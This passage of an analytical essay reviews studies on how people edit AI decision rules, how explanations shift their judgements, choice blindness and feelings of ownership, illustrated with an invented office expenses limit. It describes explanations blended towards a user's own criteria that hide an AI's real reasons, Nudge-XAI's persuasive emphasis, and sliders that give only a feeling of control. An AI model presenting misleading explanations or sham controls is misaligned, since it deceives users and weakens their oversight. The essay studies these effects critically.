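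It is unclear how the map helped. Lee and Teo suggest that it let people judge whether an edit made a case more consistent with similar ones. But the method that draws the map uses the edited ratings and tends to place cases with the same rating together, so a case might move towards its new group partly because the edit had assigned it to that group. The map could therefore make a bad edit look more consistent than it was. The performance gains suggest that people were not badly misled in this study, at least about the patient they were assessing.

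### When a good edit makes the system worse

When Lee and Teo applied the edits across patients, the map had the opposite effect. Edits made with the simpler preview slightly improved overall performance, while edits made with the map reduced it. Expertise didn't prevent this loss, since the therapists' edits with the map lowered overall performance by 2.95 points, compared with 6.46 for the other participants' edits.

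One reason is that patients differ. The AI rated how fully a patient completed the movement and how much the patient compensated by leaning the trunk or raising the shoulder. Lee and Teo note that compensation has to be judged patient by patient. They also retrained the network on everyone's corrected ratings together. At best, this raised performance by about 2 points on the range of movement and lowered it by about 15 on compensation.

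The fuller preview may have made the problem worse by helping people fit their edits more closely to one patient. A threshold that suits someone with a stiff shoulder may be wrong for most other people. This would explain why the map increased the gain for individual patients and reduced the benefit to others. The harm came from using those edits more widely. The participants would not have been wrong to make them, because the rules they edited applied to one patient by default.

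People's reasons often have a limited scope in the same way. Dix and colleagues give the example of someone on a hiring panel who prefers one candidate because of a PhD and a good publication record, but on another occasion prefers a candidate with industrial experience and large grants. These preferences are consistent if each reason applies only to candidates of a certain kind. But if a program put the PhD at the top of a decision tree, it would test every candidate for one, including the candidate from industry.

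The manager could easily make an edit like this. Suppose her sales staff often stay in expensive cities, and their claims between 500 and 600 are nearly always in order. Tired of reviewing hotel bills, she raises the limit for large claims from 500 to 600. In the rest of the office, claims of that size usually contain errors. These invented figures are for a year's claims with receipts between the two limits, which her edit would send through unread:

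| | Sound claims no longer stopped | Claims with errors now paid | Change in mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 18 | 2 | −16 |
| Rest of the office | 5 | 25 | +20 |
| Whole office | 23 | 27 | +4 |

If the preview covered only the sales claims she had been looking at, it would show 16 fewer mistakes, even though the same edit would cause four more across the whole office. She could avoid this by using the higher limit only for sales, but that would add a criterion to the rule. She might also have to explain to someone in the workshop why a colleague in sales can spend 550 without a review.

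### What a preview has to show

A preview should therefore show which cases an edit will apply to, and separate its effects on the cases the user had in mind from its effects on other cases. The manager could then choose whether to change the limit for sales or for the whole office before anything took effect. The software could suggest a scope, but it shouldn't silently turn her exception for one group into a general rule. Dix and colleagues also ask who has the authority to decide whether feedback is local or global. In a larger company, the manager might be entitled to change the limit for her own office but not for the others.

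An overall accuracy figure is not enough even when the scope is clear. The change makes 23 improvements and introduces 27 new errors, but the overall figure shows only a rise of four mistakes. The preview should count the two separately and let her open the claims behind each number. She may decide that paying a faulty claim for 590 is much worse than delaying a sound one, or that neither bothers her. She may also find a problem that no accuracy figure records, such as a new employee who would wait longer than anyone else for a refund.

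Some of these cases should be ones that neither she nor the system used to work out the edit. Otherwise the preview mostly shows that a rule designed around certain claims works well on those claims. Lee and Teo used held-out data to evaluate the edits in their study. They recommend further safeguards before anyone applies edits more widely, including updating each task separately, resolving conflicts between edits, and limiting how far retraining can change the model.

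A reliable preview in RuleEdit or CoExplain would have to run the cases through whatever makes the final decision. In RuleEdit, the user's rule is only one vote among several, so a preview of that rule's decisions alone could differ from the final decision about the patient. CoExplain has a smaller version of the same problem, because the tree on the screen occasionally gives a different answer from the network it describes.

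Even then, a preview based on old cases assumes that people will keep behaving as before. If the sales staff learn that nobody reads claims under 600, some may start choosing hotels that cost 590. The manager can't tell from last year's claims how many will do this, so she would have to check the new limit again after a few months.

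## How explanations shift users' criteria

Before the manager accepts a limit of 430, the software will probably show her an explanation of why it is better than 500. The explanation may help her judge the change, but it can also be enough by itself to make her agree, whether or not the change is good.

It can do this by giving her a reason for 430, such as that errors become common from that point, when she had no reason for 500. People also tend to stay close to a figure they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring, so if she finds 430 too strict, she may settle on 450 and never return to 500. The software can also use her own words. If she often complains about sloppy paperwork, it can present the lower limit as a way to catch sloppy paperwork, even if it arrived at 430 for some other reason.

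### Explanations built from the user's own criteria

Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, measured the effects of explanations that use a person's own criteria. They ran an online experiment with 167 people and three tasks: predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and whether someone would want a second date.

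Participants first made decisions without AI, and the researchers inferred from these how much each criterion mattered to each person. In the main phase, participants gave an initial answer to a case, saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and then gave a final answer. They did this for 50 cases. The predictions were always the AI's real ones, but the explanations were a blend:

> criteria in the explanation = α × the user's criteria + (1 − α) × the AI's criteria

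The researchers set α to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 in random order, with ten cases at each value. At 0, the explanation showed the AI's criteria, at 1 it showed the participant's own, and the values in between blended the two. Participants did not know about the blending at this stage.

Suppose the expenses software stops a claim for 90 with no receipt, mainly because the supplier is new. The manager cares about receipts and amounts and has never thought about suppliers. With invented weights, the blend at 0.75 would look like this:

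| | AI's criteria | Manager's criteria | Shown to the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| New supplier | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Missing receipt | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Amount | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The supplier was the main reason for the decision, but the explanation makes it look the least important.

People agreed with the AI more often about incomes and dating as its explanations moved towards their own criteria. The increase was statistically significant on both tasks when α was at least 0.75, and on dating it was already significant at 0.25. On reoffending, agreement didn't change significantly, but people trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with it. According to Yang and colleagues, matching the explanations to people's criteria also reduced the differences in susceptibility between people who usually resist advice and people who don't.

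At α = 1, the explanation contained only criteria the participant already used, so the extra agreement is very unlikely to have come from learning the AI's reasons for its prediction. The extra agreement may still have improved some answers, since the AI may well have predicted incomes better than the participants did. But the honest explanations seem to have given people reasons for doubt that the blending removed.

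The experiment measured participants' decisions, not their criteria, so their criteria may not have changed. That would be a separate problem if the manager were approving a rule, because she could accept a criterion about new suppliers while believing that the software was acting on her concern about receipts.

After the main phase, the researchers told participants about the adjustment and asked what they thought of it. For the high-stakes task, 71.8 per cent objected to adjusting explanations in this way, 95.2 per cent thought disclosure was necessary, and 64.7 per cent wanted it to be mandatory. For the dating task, participants still expected disclosure but were more tolerant of the adjustment, even though a slight adjustment was enough to change their answers.

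An explanation that matches the user's criteria can also be accurate. In Tsuchiya and Baba's decision aid, the model behind each prediction fit the criteria the user had chosen, whereas Yang and colleagues changed only the explanation of the prediction.

### Following advice that is wrong

Even an untailored explanation can increase people's reliance on bad advice. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, asked 218 people to rate six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw the applicants' CVs and an algorithm's suitability score for each one. The score was accurate for three applicants and 40 per cent too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features had affected each score.

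People who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who didn't, although the researchers had expected the charts to expose the errors. One chart, for example, showed an applicant's final grade counting heavily against them, while the CV showed that the grade was above average. People who saw the charts also rated their understanding of the algorithm higher, at 3.04 out of 5 compared with 2.58.

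This effect was small, with a correlation of 0.17 between seeing a chart and staying close to a wrong score. It also came from an exploratory analysis, run after the data had failed to support the main hypothesis about explanations. The paper reports two p-values as below 0.001, but the test statistics beside them correspond to values nearer 0.01. The result is probably real, but it deserves less confidence than the paper's figures suggest. *The explanation makes sense*, a 2026 study of people classifying news articles with AI help, offers some support. Its participants became more confident even when the AI's label differed from the reference label.

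Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, looked for the psychology behind such mistakes. They asked 200 people whether various cars were worth more than $15,000, and arranged for the AI adviser to be wrong half the time. People who found the AI's reasoning clear tended to consider it more competent and to hold it more responsible for the outcome. Both attitudes went with giving up a correct first answer for a wrong one. (Among people with similar attitudes, those who found the reasoning clearer made fewer of these mistakes.)

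The paper treats this as evidence that explanations can backfire, but seeing explanations correlated only 0.105 with these mistakes, which could easily be chance in a sample of 200. The mistakes were more strongly linked to questionnaire answers, but participants gave those answers after the task. Someone who had just deferred to the AI on several cars might have rated it as competent for that reason.

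A detailed explanation may also affect how independent people feel. In *The Transparency Paradox* (Margondai, Willox and colleagues, 2026), 557 students, mostly of business, imagined making decisions such as hiring someone or choosing a supplier. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations, but half also read six to eight points in support of each. The students then rated how independent they would feel, including whether the decision would feel like theirs. Those who read the detailed reasons averaged 3.73 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the others.

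Margondai and colleagues overstate this result when they call it a robust paradox. The difference was significant in only two of the six scenarios they report, and a general question about autonomy at the end showed no difference. Both groups were equally free to reject the recommendations, so the study measured their sense of autonomy rather than their actual control. That feeling may be a poor guide to actual control. The manager might feel slightly overruled by a long, honest list of reasons but perfectly comfortable with a misleading one that repeats her own views.

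### When a reason exposes bad advice

Explanations can also help people reject bad advice. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as loan officers and decide on real loans of $10,000 using an AI's predictions of default. Participants were more likely to override the AI's recommendation when explanations revealed that it penalised non-White or female borrowers. The advice was unfair, although following it would have maximised the lender's profit.

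Chan's participants could object to this reason as soon as they read it, because many of them presumably disapproved of discrimination already. The people rating job applicants had a harder task because they had to compare each bar of a chart with the CV to find the mistake. Blending would have obscured the discrimination in Chan's explanations. If a participant gave no weight to a borrower's sex, an explanation with α at 0.75 would have shown only a quarter of the AI's penalty for being a woman, and one with α at 1 would have shown none of it.

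However, people do not always want explanations. Harvard's digital research institute, D3, reports that roughly 80 per cent of the participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45 per cent chose to see explanations. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations. A manager under pressure to cut costs might similarly prefer not to learn why the software rates certain suppliers poorly.

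### Defending a choice one never made

In all these experiments, people knew which opinions were theirs and which came from the AI, but people can lose track of that too. In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed back the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but sometimes secretly swapped it for the rejected one. People missed most of the swaps and explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* cites comparisons of people's reasons for real and swapped choices, which found no significant difference in features such as certainty and specificity.

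The effect extends to opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave people a paper survey on moral questions and used a magic trick to reverse two of their answers. Sixty-nine per cent of participants missed at least one reversal, and participants often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked moments before.

Participants detected changes more often in *Self-delivered misinformation*, a later experiment. They corrected 61 per cent of 161 altered answers, but 72 per cent of participants missed at least one of three changes. An AI version, *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers and swapped their choices in 200 trials. It also found choice blindness, although some people who couldn't identify a swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice.

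Ordinary software could accidentally mislead an office manager much as a magic trick would. Suppose she asks a language model to tidy her rule, and the new version appears under the heading "Your rule" with 430 in place of 500. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (2024) warns that people can miss an AI's choices in plain sight, or may not recognise them as choices at all. If she approves the new version without noticing the change, the record will still show that she agreed to the limit of 430.

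Asking her to justify the limit might not reveal the mistake, because she could probably think of a good reason for 430 on the spot. So the fact that someone can defend a rule is weaker evidence that they endorse it than it seems. She would be more likely to notice if the question about receipts had disappeared, because she has her own reasons for that part of the rule.

None of these experiments involved decision rules, and the trick may work less well on a screen. *Magic on the Menu*, a review of magic involving food and drink, notes that the original face experiment works better with an experimenter than on a computer. The participants also had to answer straight away, whereas the manager can reread her rule next week, though she will do so only if she suspects that something has changed.

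### Telling informing from steering

Suppose the manager accepts the limit of 430 after reading an explanation about sloppy paperwork, then learns that the software chose this theme because she responds to it. If she still wants the limit because 30 of the 45 extra claims it would stop contain errors, the theme did little more than get her attention. If she feels tricked and goes back to 500, the presentation was probably what persuaded her.

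The philosopher John Christman's historical account of autonomy contains a similar condition. Roughly, even if a person is content with a desire now, it is her own only if paying attention to how she acquired it would not lead her to resist that process.

This test could give the wrong answer when applied to the manager. She might reject a good limit out of annoyance, or keep a bad one because she has had months to think of reasons for it. Choice blindness shows how easily people come up with such reasons. Asking her soon after the decision would reduce the second problem. Yang and colleagues could have run this test by letting participants revisit some of their answers after learning about the adjustment.

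Another question is whether an equally fluent case for the opposite change would have persuaded her as easily. Such a case can be easy to write. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to argue both sides of everyday dilemmas from the same value. Someone who puts family first might be told to decline a promotion because children need a parent at home, or to accept it because the money will provide for them.

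In one study, 121 participants saw advice from three AI advisers on eight dilemmas. The first adviser shared the participant's values and recommended the decision those values seemed to favour. The second recommended the same decision for different reasons, and the third used the participant's values to argue for the opposite decision. When participants chose which adviser they would rather ask, they picked the third 40 per cent of the time, about 8 percentage points more often than the first.

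This shows that people can find an argument based on their own values appealing whichever decision it supports, so the appeal is not much of a reason to accept the decision. It does not show that the third adviser changed anyone's mind, since people may simply like to hear a challenge from someone who shares their values. The researchers also inferred the favoured decision from a questionnaire, so the "opposite" advice may sometimes have been what the participant already wanted to do.

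The expenses software could write one case for lowering the manager's limit to 430 and another for raising it to 570, both based on fairness to colleagues. Reading the first would affect how she judged the second, but a company with many managers could split them at random and show one case to each half. If 85 per cent accepted the lower limit and 80 per cent the higher one, the wording would probably explain most of the acceptance. If the figures were 85 and 20, the managers would be responding to some difference between the limits, such as the audit results. Both cases would have to be true, because false claims could make the higher limit look just as good.

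The high acceptance rate that Chen and colleagues reported for CoExplain cannot answer this question, because nobody tried to persuade its users to accept the opposite edits.

Whether the agreement lasts is another, weaker clue. If the manager loses interest in 430 within days, before any new claims have come in, the wording probably mattered more than the evidence. But *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* notes that people often come to like an option more after choosing it, so she may grow attached to 430 merely because she accepted it. She may also abandon a limit she accepted for good reasons if her criteria drift.

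### Whether all advice steers

One could reply that all advice influences people. An auditor who tells the manager about errors between 430 and 500 also wants to change her mind, and any explanation has to present some information first. Fukuchi and Yamada (2024) defend deliberate influence in *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?* Their Nudge-XAI approach uses a model of the user to predict how different presentations would affect her decision, then chooses the one that is expected to bring it closest to the AI's. They base it on libertarian paternalism, the idea of guiding people towards better choices while leaving them free to choose otherwise.

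In one experiment, people traded shares with virtual money for 45 simulated days while a robot presented explanations of an AI's price forecasts. The robot could emphasise an explanation by raising its voice, swinging its left arm and lighting up its eyes. Fukuchi and Yamada later sorted the 51 participants into four groups by how they had traded. One group followed the AI closely and earned the most, while another initially traded against it and earned the least.

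Fukuchi and Yamada take this variety as evidence that people kept their freedom of choice. People were free in the sense that nobody forced them to trade. But the variety shows only that the nudges did not work on everyone, and they could still have bypassed the judgement of the people they did move.

The reply is right that no presentation is neutral, but some kinds of influence keep much more of their force than others once the user learns about them. The auditor's figures would still matter to the manager if she knew exactly why the auditor had mentioned them, and an honest auditor could not produce equally good figures for a limit of 570. But a blended explanation would lose most of its force once she learned that the supplier was the real reason.

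Nudge-XAI is a harder case, because the robot changes the emphasis of an explanation but not its content. A user who learned why it had swung its arm might well not mind, and keep her shares. But the robot would emphasise the opposite trade just as strongly if the AI's strategy favoured it, so the nudge is only as good as that strategy. The strategy was good in the simulation, where it could earn 90,000 yen, more than most participants made. Fukuchi and Yamada accept that they would need to repeat the experiment with a less reliable AI to find out whether people could still avoid its mistakes.

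## What makes an adjusted rule feel like one's own

The manager might keep the limit of 430 after hearing every argument against it and still think of it as the software's number. Her sense of ownership may depend on whether she wrote it, moved it a little, asked for it or only clicked "accept". The relevant experiments are mostly about personal goals, forecasts and pieces of writing, so applying their results to her rule requires some caution.

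### Goals written by a person or by a model

Early in 2026, Chi and colleagues asked 470 American adults to write at least 100 words about their past year. One group then read that a good goal is specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound, and wrote three personal goals of 30 to 50 words each. The other group received three goals that GPT-5.2, a language model, had based on their reflections, and retyped them word for word so that both groups did a similar amount of typing. The researchers had registered their main hypotheses in advance, including that people would feel less ownership of the model's goals.

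| | Own goals | Model's goals |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of form (out of 5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| Psychological ownership (out of 7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment (out of 7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| Acted on two or more goals within two weeks | 72.8% | 46.6% |

A second language model scored the form of the goals, and human raters who checked 90 of them found a similar gap. The last row covers the 332 people who came back after two weeks and relies on their own reports of what they had done.

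Ownership ratings were more than twice as spread out for the model's goals as for people's own goals, so some people evidently did regard a retyped goal as theirs. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who had retyped the goals rated their authorship of them at 36 on average. That seems high for people who chose none of the words, but the goals did come from their reflections. A manager who complains about sloppy paperwork and receives a rule against it might also feel that the rule is partly their own.

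People with less general confidence in their abilities lost more ownership than confident people. Chi and colleagues find this troubling because they expect these people to be the most likely to ask an AI for help. But confidence accounted for only a small part of the variation, and confident people also felt much less ownership of the model's goals.

### Did the feeling cause the action?

Chi and colleagues argue that people did less about the model's goals partly because the goals felt less like their own. They support this with a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of who wrote the goals into a part that passes through ownership and a part that doesn't:

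> total effect = a × b + direct effect

Here a is the difference in ownership between the two groups, and b is how strongly ownership is associated with action among people in the same group. If either is zero, none of the effect passes through ownership. For action, the effect through ownership (a × b) was 0.41 and the direct effect was 0.84, so ownership accounted for about a third of the total. These figures are log-odds, and an effect of 0.41 multiplies the odds of acting by about 1.5. The 95 per cent interval for a × b ran from 0.02 to 0.81, so the true share could be much smaller or larger. In the same kind of analysis, how well formed the goals were played no role in the loss of ownership or commitment.

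The weak point is b, because the researchers randomised who wrote the goals but not how much ownership people felt. Suppose the model gives one person a goal about running, which she has wanted to take up for years, and gives another person a goal about the garage, which she mentioned only in passing. The first person will probably feel more ownership and do more about her goal, even if the feeling has no effect on what she does. Chi and colleagues consider the causal direction clear, because they measured ownership two weeks before they asked about action. That order rules out the possibility that acting on the goals created the earlier feeling, but a well-chosen goal could still have produced both.

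For questionnaire answers such as commitment and importance, ownership accounted for between 84 and 108 per cent of the effect. (A share above 100 means the remaining direct effect pointed the other way.) These figures are larger than the one for action but are weaker evidence, because people answered all the questions in one sitting, apparently with the ownership questions after the others. Someone who agrees that a goal "reflects what I truly want" and then that it feels like her goal may have given the same answer twice.

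Even if the feeling of ownership matters, this experiment tested replacing people's goals, not adjusting them. The model didn't revise goals that participants had written, and participants couldn't edit the ones it produced. Chi and colleagues sensibly recommend tools that suggest revisions to a person's own draft, but they didn't test this approach. When a system changes 500 to 430 in a rule the manager wrote, most of her work is still there, so she might lose far less of that feeling than the people who retyped their goals.

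The manager's rule also differs from a personal goal in that it governs her colleagues, not mainly herself. Her attachment to a limit, however strong, doesn't help someone who is still waiting for 450.

### Permission to change a little

People sometimes accept a machine's work much more readily if they can change it slightly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) showed this for forecasts. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to stop using an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes, even when it forecasts better than people do.

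In three studies, participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm built by experts, and were rewarded for accuracy. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts. This held even when the researchers severely restricted the changes, so having some control seems to have mattered more than how much control participants had.

The participants who could make changes also forecast better, because more of them used the algorithm. Small changes can't do much harm if the algorithm is good enough. For example, an algorithm's forecasts might be off by 10 points on average and a person's own by 20. If she can move each of the algorithm's forecasts by up to 5 points, her average error will be at most 15, even if she always moves them in the wrong direction.

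These studies measured which forecasts people were willing to use, not whether they felt the forecasts were theirs. Participants also changed the algorithm's forecasts, not the rule behind them. The idea is still easy to apply to the expenses software, which could let the manager move the proposed limit of 430 by up to 20 in either direction. She might accept a limit of 440 more happily if she chose it herself than if the software proposed it as final.

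Her choice would be real, since claims for 435 would now go through. But she could not choose 500, and she might not notice that the software had ruled it out. If a small adjustment is enough to persuade people to use a rule, a designer has little commercial reason to offer a large one. Her willingness to use the rule is therefore poor evidence that she controls it.

### Length, effort and thought

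Research on writing with AI helps show which contributions make a result feel like one's own. People usually feel less ownership of a text when an AI has helped to write it. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), Zhang, Bu and Dhillon had 176 people write an email alone, a proposal with AI suggestions and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI coach called Emma. People rated their ownership of the two assisted texts about 0.85 to 1 point lower on a 7-point scale than their ownership of the email. Some of this difference may reflect the different kinds of text, but earlier studies also found lower ownership with AI help. Presenting the AI as a coach with a name and a purpose didn't prevent the loss.

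One way to raise ownership is to have the user contribute more before the AI starts. In an earlier experiment by Joshi and Vogel, people gave an AI instructions of 3 to 150 words for a short story, and those who wrote more felt more ownership of the result. But a strict minimum length would annoy anyone who wanted something simple. In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership when Writing with AI* (2026), Joshi and Vogel therefore tried making short instructions tedious to send. Anyone who wrote fewer than 150 words had to hold down a button for up to a minute or move a slider up and down up to 225 times. The 29 participants used an ordinary button first and then both of the tedious versions.

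| | Ordinary button | Holding the button | Pumping the slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length of instructions (words) | 15 | 35 | 49 |
| Median ownership (out of 100) | 28 | 41 | 47.5 |

Length itself seems to have been a fairly small part of the reason. The correlation between ownership and the number of words was only 0.28, compared with 0.50 for how mentally demanding people found the task. In a second experiment, with 30 new participants, the software also suggested details that people could add. The median length rose to about 150 words with the button or slider, but ownership was not detectably higher than in the first experiment. Joshi and Vogel think that mental effort may matter more than length, or that the suggestions influenced what people wrote about and so made the stories feel less personal. (Because the ordinary button always came first, practice may also explain some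 of the original increase.)

If putting thought into a rule is what makes it feel like the manager's own, filling in a form with a long description of her office may do little to help. Deciding ten borderline claims would take her less typing and more thought, and would give the system more information about what she wants.

### Deciding and approving

In a survey by Wei and colleagues, respondents each described one task done with AI that felt like their own and one that didn't. They said that ownership depended on who had led the work. One said of a task that didn't feel like theirs, "I reviewed, I looked, I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." Oddly, fewer respondents said they could definitely have done the task without AI when it felt like their own (42 per cent) than when it didn't (63 per cent).

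The tasks people felt they owned tended to be ones they cared about and directed. Many of the tasks they disowned were chores, such as routine emails and formatting, which they could do but didn't want to. The pattern therefore doesn't mean that being unable to do a task makes people feel they own it. Similarly, the manager could feel that a rule was hers if she had decided what the analysis was for, even though she could never have analysed a thousand claims herself.

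Some respondents also felt more ownership after the AI had produced something bad, because rejecting it helped them find out what they wanted. A poor proposal might do the same for the manager. If the software suggested reviewing every claim from a first-time supplier, and she refused because that would include the sandwich from the new café, she would have a reason for leaving suppliers out of her rule. The rule would not change, but she might well feel more strongly that it was hers.

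But being able to refuse a change may not be enough to make a rule feel like one's own. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), Ma, Jazmati and colleagues gave 800 people 15 minutes to prepare for a negotiation over food aid for a refugee camp. One group worked without AI, a second had a chatbot, and a third received a complete AI analysis of the case under headings that professional negotiators use. The fourth group started with only the headings, and the AI filled in the analysis as they talked to it. After the first conversation, they could apply or reject each change the AI proposed.

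People felt less ownership of their preparation when they had AI help, and less with the arranged analysis than with the plain chatbot. Those who built up the analysis and approved the changes did not feel detectably more ownership than those who received it complete. An "apply" button therefore did little to increase ownership, at least within 15 minutes. The results include fewer than half of the 1,712 people who entered the study, and completion rates differed between the groups, so small differences are weak evidence.

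Ma and colleagues also asked whether people had felt in control of the process and free to use, revise or ignore what they were given. The average rating was between 5.04 and 5.12 out of 7 in all four groups. People with AI help felt as free as people without it, but the result felt less like their own. Both feelings could be accurate, because people chose whether to use the AI's analysis, but much of what they used was the AI's work. A company that asked its managers only whether they felt in control of the expenses software might miss this loss of ownership.

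### A good fit and the chance to revise

An AI's work can feel like one's own because it suits one's tastes or because one has had a hand in shaping it. Ahmed and colleagues separated these in their experiment on apps that a language model built to help people walk more, eat better or spend less time on screens. All the participants answered three questions about their interests, motivation and daily life, but the model saw the answers in only half of the generated-app groups. Separately, half of these groups could ask for up to three revisions. The table gives the average ownership out of 5, with 60 people in each group:

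| | No revisions | Up to three revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Model did not see the answers | 2.88 | 2.80 |
| Model saw the answers | 3.49 | 3.16 |

People felt the most ownership when their app reflected their answers and they could not revise it. Since everyone had answered the same questions, the effort of answering cannot explain the difference. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that people feel ownership of a result when they recognise themselves in it, even if they did not work on it. This comparison was exploratory and one of many, and they did not correct for multiple comparisons, so the finding needs to be replicated.

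Being able to revise the app made no detectable difference to ownership. People who asked for three revisions had an average ownership score of 2.57, compared with 3.49 for people who asked for one, but people who started with a disappointing app presumably revised it more. The revision method was also poor, because the model rebuilt the whole app each time from the original plan and the latest request, without seeing the current version or earlier requests. Someone who asked for larger buttons could lose a feature they liked. One participant preferred their second version to the last, and others had trouble putting what they wanted into words.

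Ahmed and colleagues cite a contrasting earlier study by Draxler and colleagues, which found that people felt more ownership when they had more influence over an AI's text, but that personalisation alone did not help. The two results may be compatible, because a person who asks for one change and receives a different app hasn't gained much influence. If the expenses software rewrote the manager's entire rule whenever she objected to one number, she might feel no more attached to the fifth version than to the first. Editing the number herself would be different, but Ahmed and colleagues did not give their participants that option.

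### Feeling ownership without influence

Adapting AI suggestions to a person's earlier writing can make a text feel more like their own even though they write less of it. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, half of the participants received suggestions adapted to a sample of their earlier writing. This raised their sense of ownership by about 0.43 points, which offset roughly half of the loss from using AI. It also increased the share of AI-suggested text in their writing by about 5 percentage points.

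A system could do something similar with rules. If the manager always writes "no receipt, no refund" in her emails, a proposal in those words might feel like hers even if its threshold came entirely from the audit. This may be harmless, and a rule in familiar language is easier to use. But the feeling would then reflect the wording much more than who chose the threshold. As with explanations blended from a person's own criteria, the familiar part could make her less curious about the rest.

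A placebo control, like the buttons at some pedestrian crossings, gives people a feeling of influence without any actual influence. The slider in Joshi and Vogel's experiment was partly like this. Moving it didn't affect the story and only unlocked the button for sending the instructions, as a message on the screen explained. One participant still reported "a slightly deeper connection since I sort of had to work for it". But 12 of the 29 participants added words after first trying the slider, so the overall rise in ownership doesn't show that moving the slider was enough to increase it.

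A cleaner test would give two groups of managers the same "strictness" slider, which would change the limit for one group but only move a needle on the screen for the other. If both groups felt equal ownership of the rule afterwards, a researcher could not use that feeling to tell which managers had any control. The managers whose slider didn't change the limit might eventually find out, but only if they checked some claims near it.

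A sense of ownership can also mislead people about how good a rule is. In the IKEA effect, people value a thing more because they put effort into making it. Chi and colleagues cite work by Norton and colleagues that found this effect regardless of the thing's quality. People also value a product more when they design it themselves, partly because they feel a sense of accomplishment. The manager who spent an evening on her limit of 500 may therefore rate it more highly than a colleague who looked at the same audit would. If the software made her spend an evening on 430, she might overrate that limit instead.

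Ahmed and colleagues present their results as evidence against this kind of effort-based account. They describe ownership as among the lowest in the group with both personalisation and revisions, which found the experience the most demanding. But by their own averages, that group ranked second in ownership among the four with generated apps, below the group with personalisation alone, which had less work to do, and above the group with neither. Effort clearly doesn't always increase ownership, and perhaps it can't when the work leads to a worse result. The study doesn't show how much effort helps when the work goes well.

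### How to measure both the feeling and the control

A questionnaire can measure the feeling of ownership, but its answers aren't evidence of anything else. Chi and colleagues asked people to rate four statements, such as "I feel like these are my goals", from 1 to 7. Ahmed and colleagues worded one of their statements to acknowledge the model's contribution, so that people could claim the app as their own and still give the model credit. For a decision rule, it would make sense to ask about each part separately, because an overall rating would hide any difference between how the manager feels about their own clause on receipts and how they feel about the limit of 430.

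The other measures require the manager to do something. In one, she predicts what the rule will decide without seeing it on the screen. In the invented office with 1,000 claims a year, lowering the limit to 430 changes 45 decisions, so a manager who had never heard of the change and kept using her old rule would still predict 955 correctly. A test of 20 random claims would include about one that could show she didn't know the new rule. It would be better to take half the test claims from those that the old and new rules decide differently, and to report her accuracy on each half separately.

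A researcher can also plant changes and see whether people catch them. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) did this with an AI writing assistant in *From Use to Oversight*. Forty-eight people wrote a cover letter with the assistant, which put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions. Half of them had watched a video about how to use the assistant, and the other half had watched a longer video that also explained how the assistant worked.

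The people who had learned how the system worked understood it better and found it easier to use. The researchers expected them to catch more mistakes, but they accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters, and their finished letters contained more errors. Rismani and colleagues suspect that understanding the system made people trust it too much. The group with the shorter video had more native English speakers (two-thirds, compared with 42 per cent), although the researchers found no sign that this explained the result. In a pilot with eight people, the result had gone the other way, so the effect of the explanation is uncertain. In the interviews, people in both groups said they had noticed mistakes, and none described leaving one in, yet some letters appear to have kept them, which a questionnaire would probably have missed.

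For the expenses rule, the planted change could be a limit of 460 in place of 430, or a missing question about receipts. It should go into a practice copy, so that no real claim depends on it. The manager should also see some versions with no change. Otherwise someone who objected to everything would get full marks:

> detection score = share of planted changes noticed − share of unchanged versions wrongly reported as changed

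We can score how well a person recognizes changes to her decision rule by subtracting her false alarm rate from her detection rate. If she notices 8 of 10 planted changes and raises 3 false alarms over 10 unchanged versions, her score is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Changes to the rule's numbers and changes to its structure should have separate scores, because people seem to know their criteria better than their thresholds. Asking her to justify the rule would be a poor substitute for this test, because people who don't notice that their choice was switched, an effect called choice blindness, can defend a choice they never made.

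The last measure is whether she can undo an adjustment. The researcher would ask her to restore the limit of 500, then run a set of claims through the software to see whether the decisions match those of the old rule. They may not match even if the screen shows 500 again. In a system that averages the user's rule with a neural network, the network may have learned from months of decisions made at 430, so some claims for 450 would still go to review. The researcher should also record whether she restored the limit without help, because she will rarely undo an adjustment if she has to call the software company to do it.

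Averaging the four results into a single ownership score would be a mistake. A manager whose slider does nothing might rate her ownership at 6 out of 7 but fail to reverse anything. The manager who inherited her rule might rate hers at 3 but pass every other test. Their averages could be similar, even though only the second manager could stop the software from delaying the wrong claims.

The results may also change with use. In Chi and colleagues' experiment, ownership of the model's goals barely changed in two weeks, from 4.19 to 4.23, while ownership of people's own goals fell from 6.22 to 5.84. But someone who ignores a goal has little reason to think about it again, while the manager uses her rule every working day. After three months of claims between 430 and 500, she might easily predict the rule's decisions and feel that the limit was hers, or she might have stopped reading the claims.

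## How an assistant should propose and record a change

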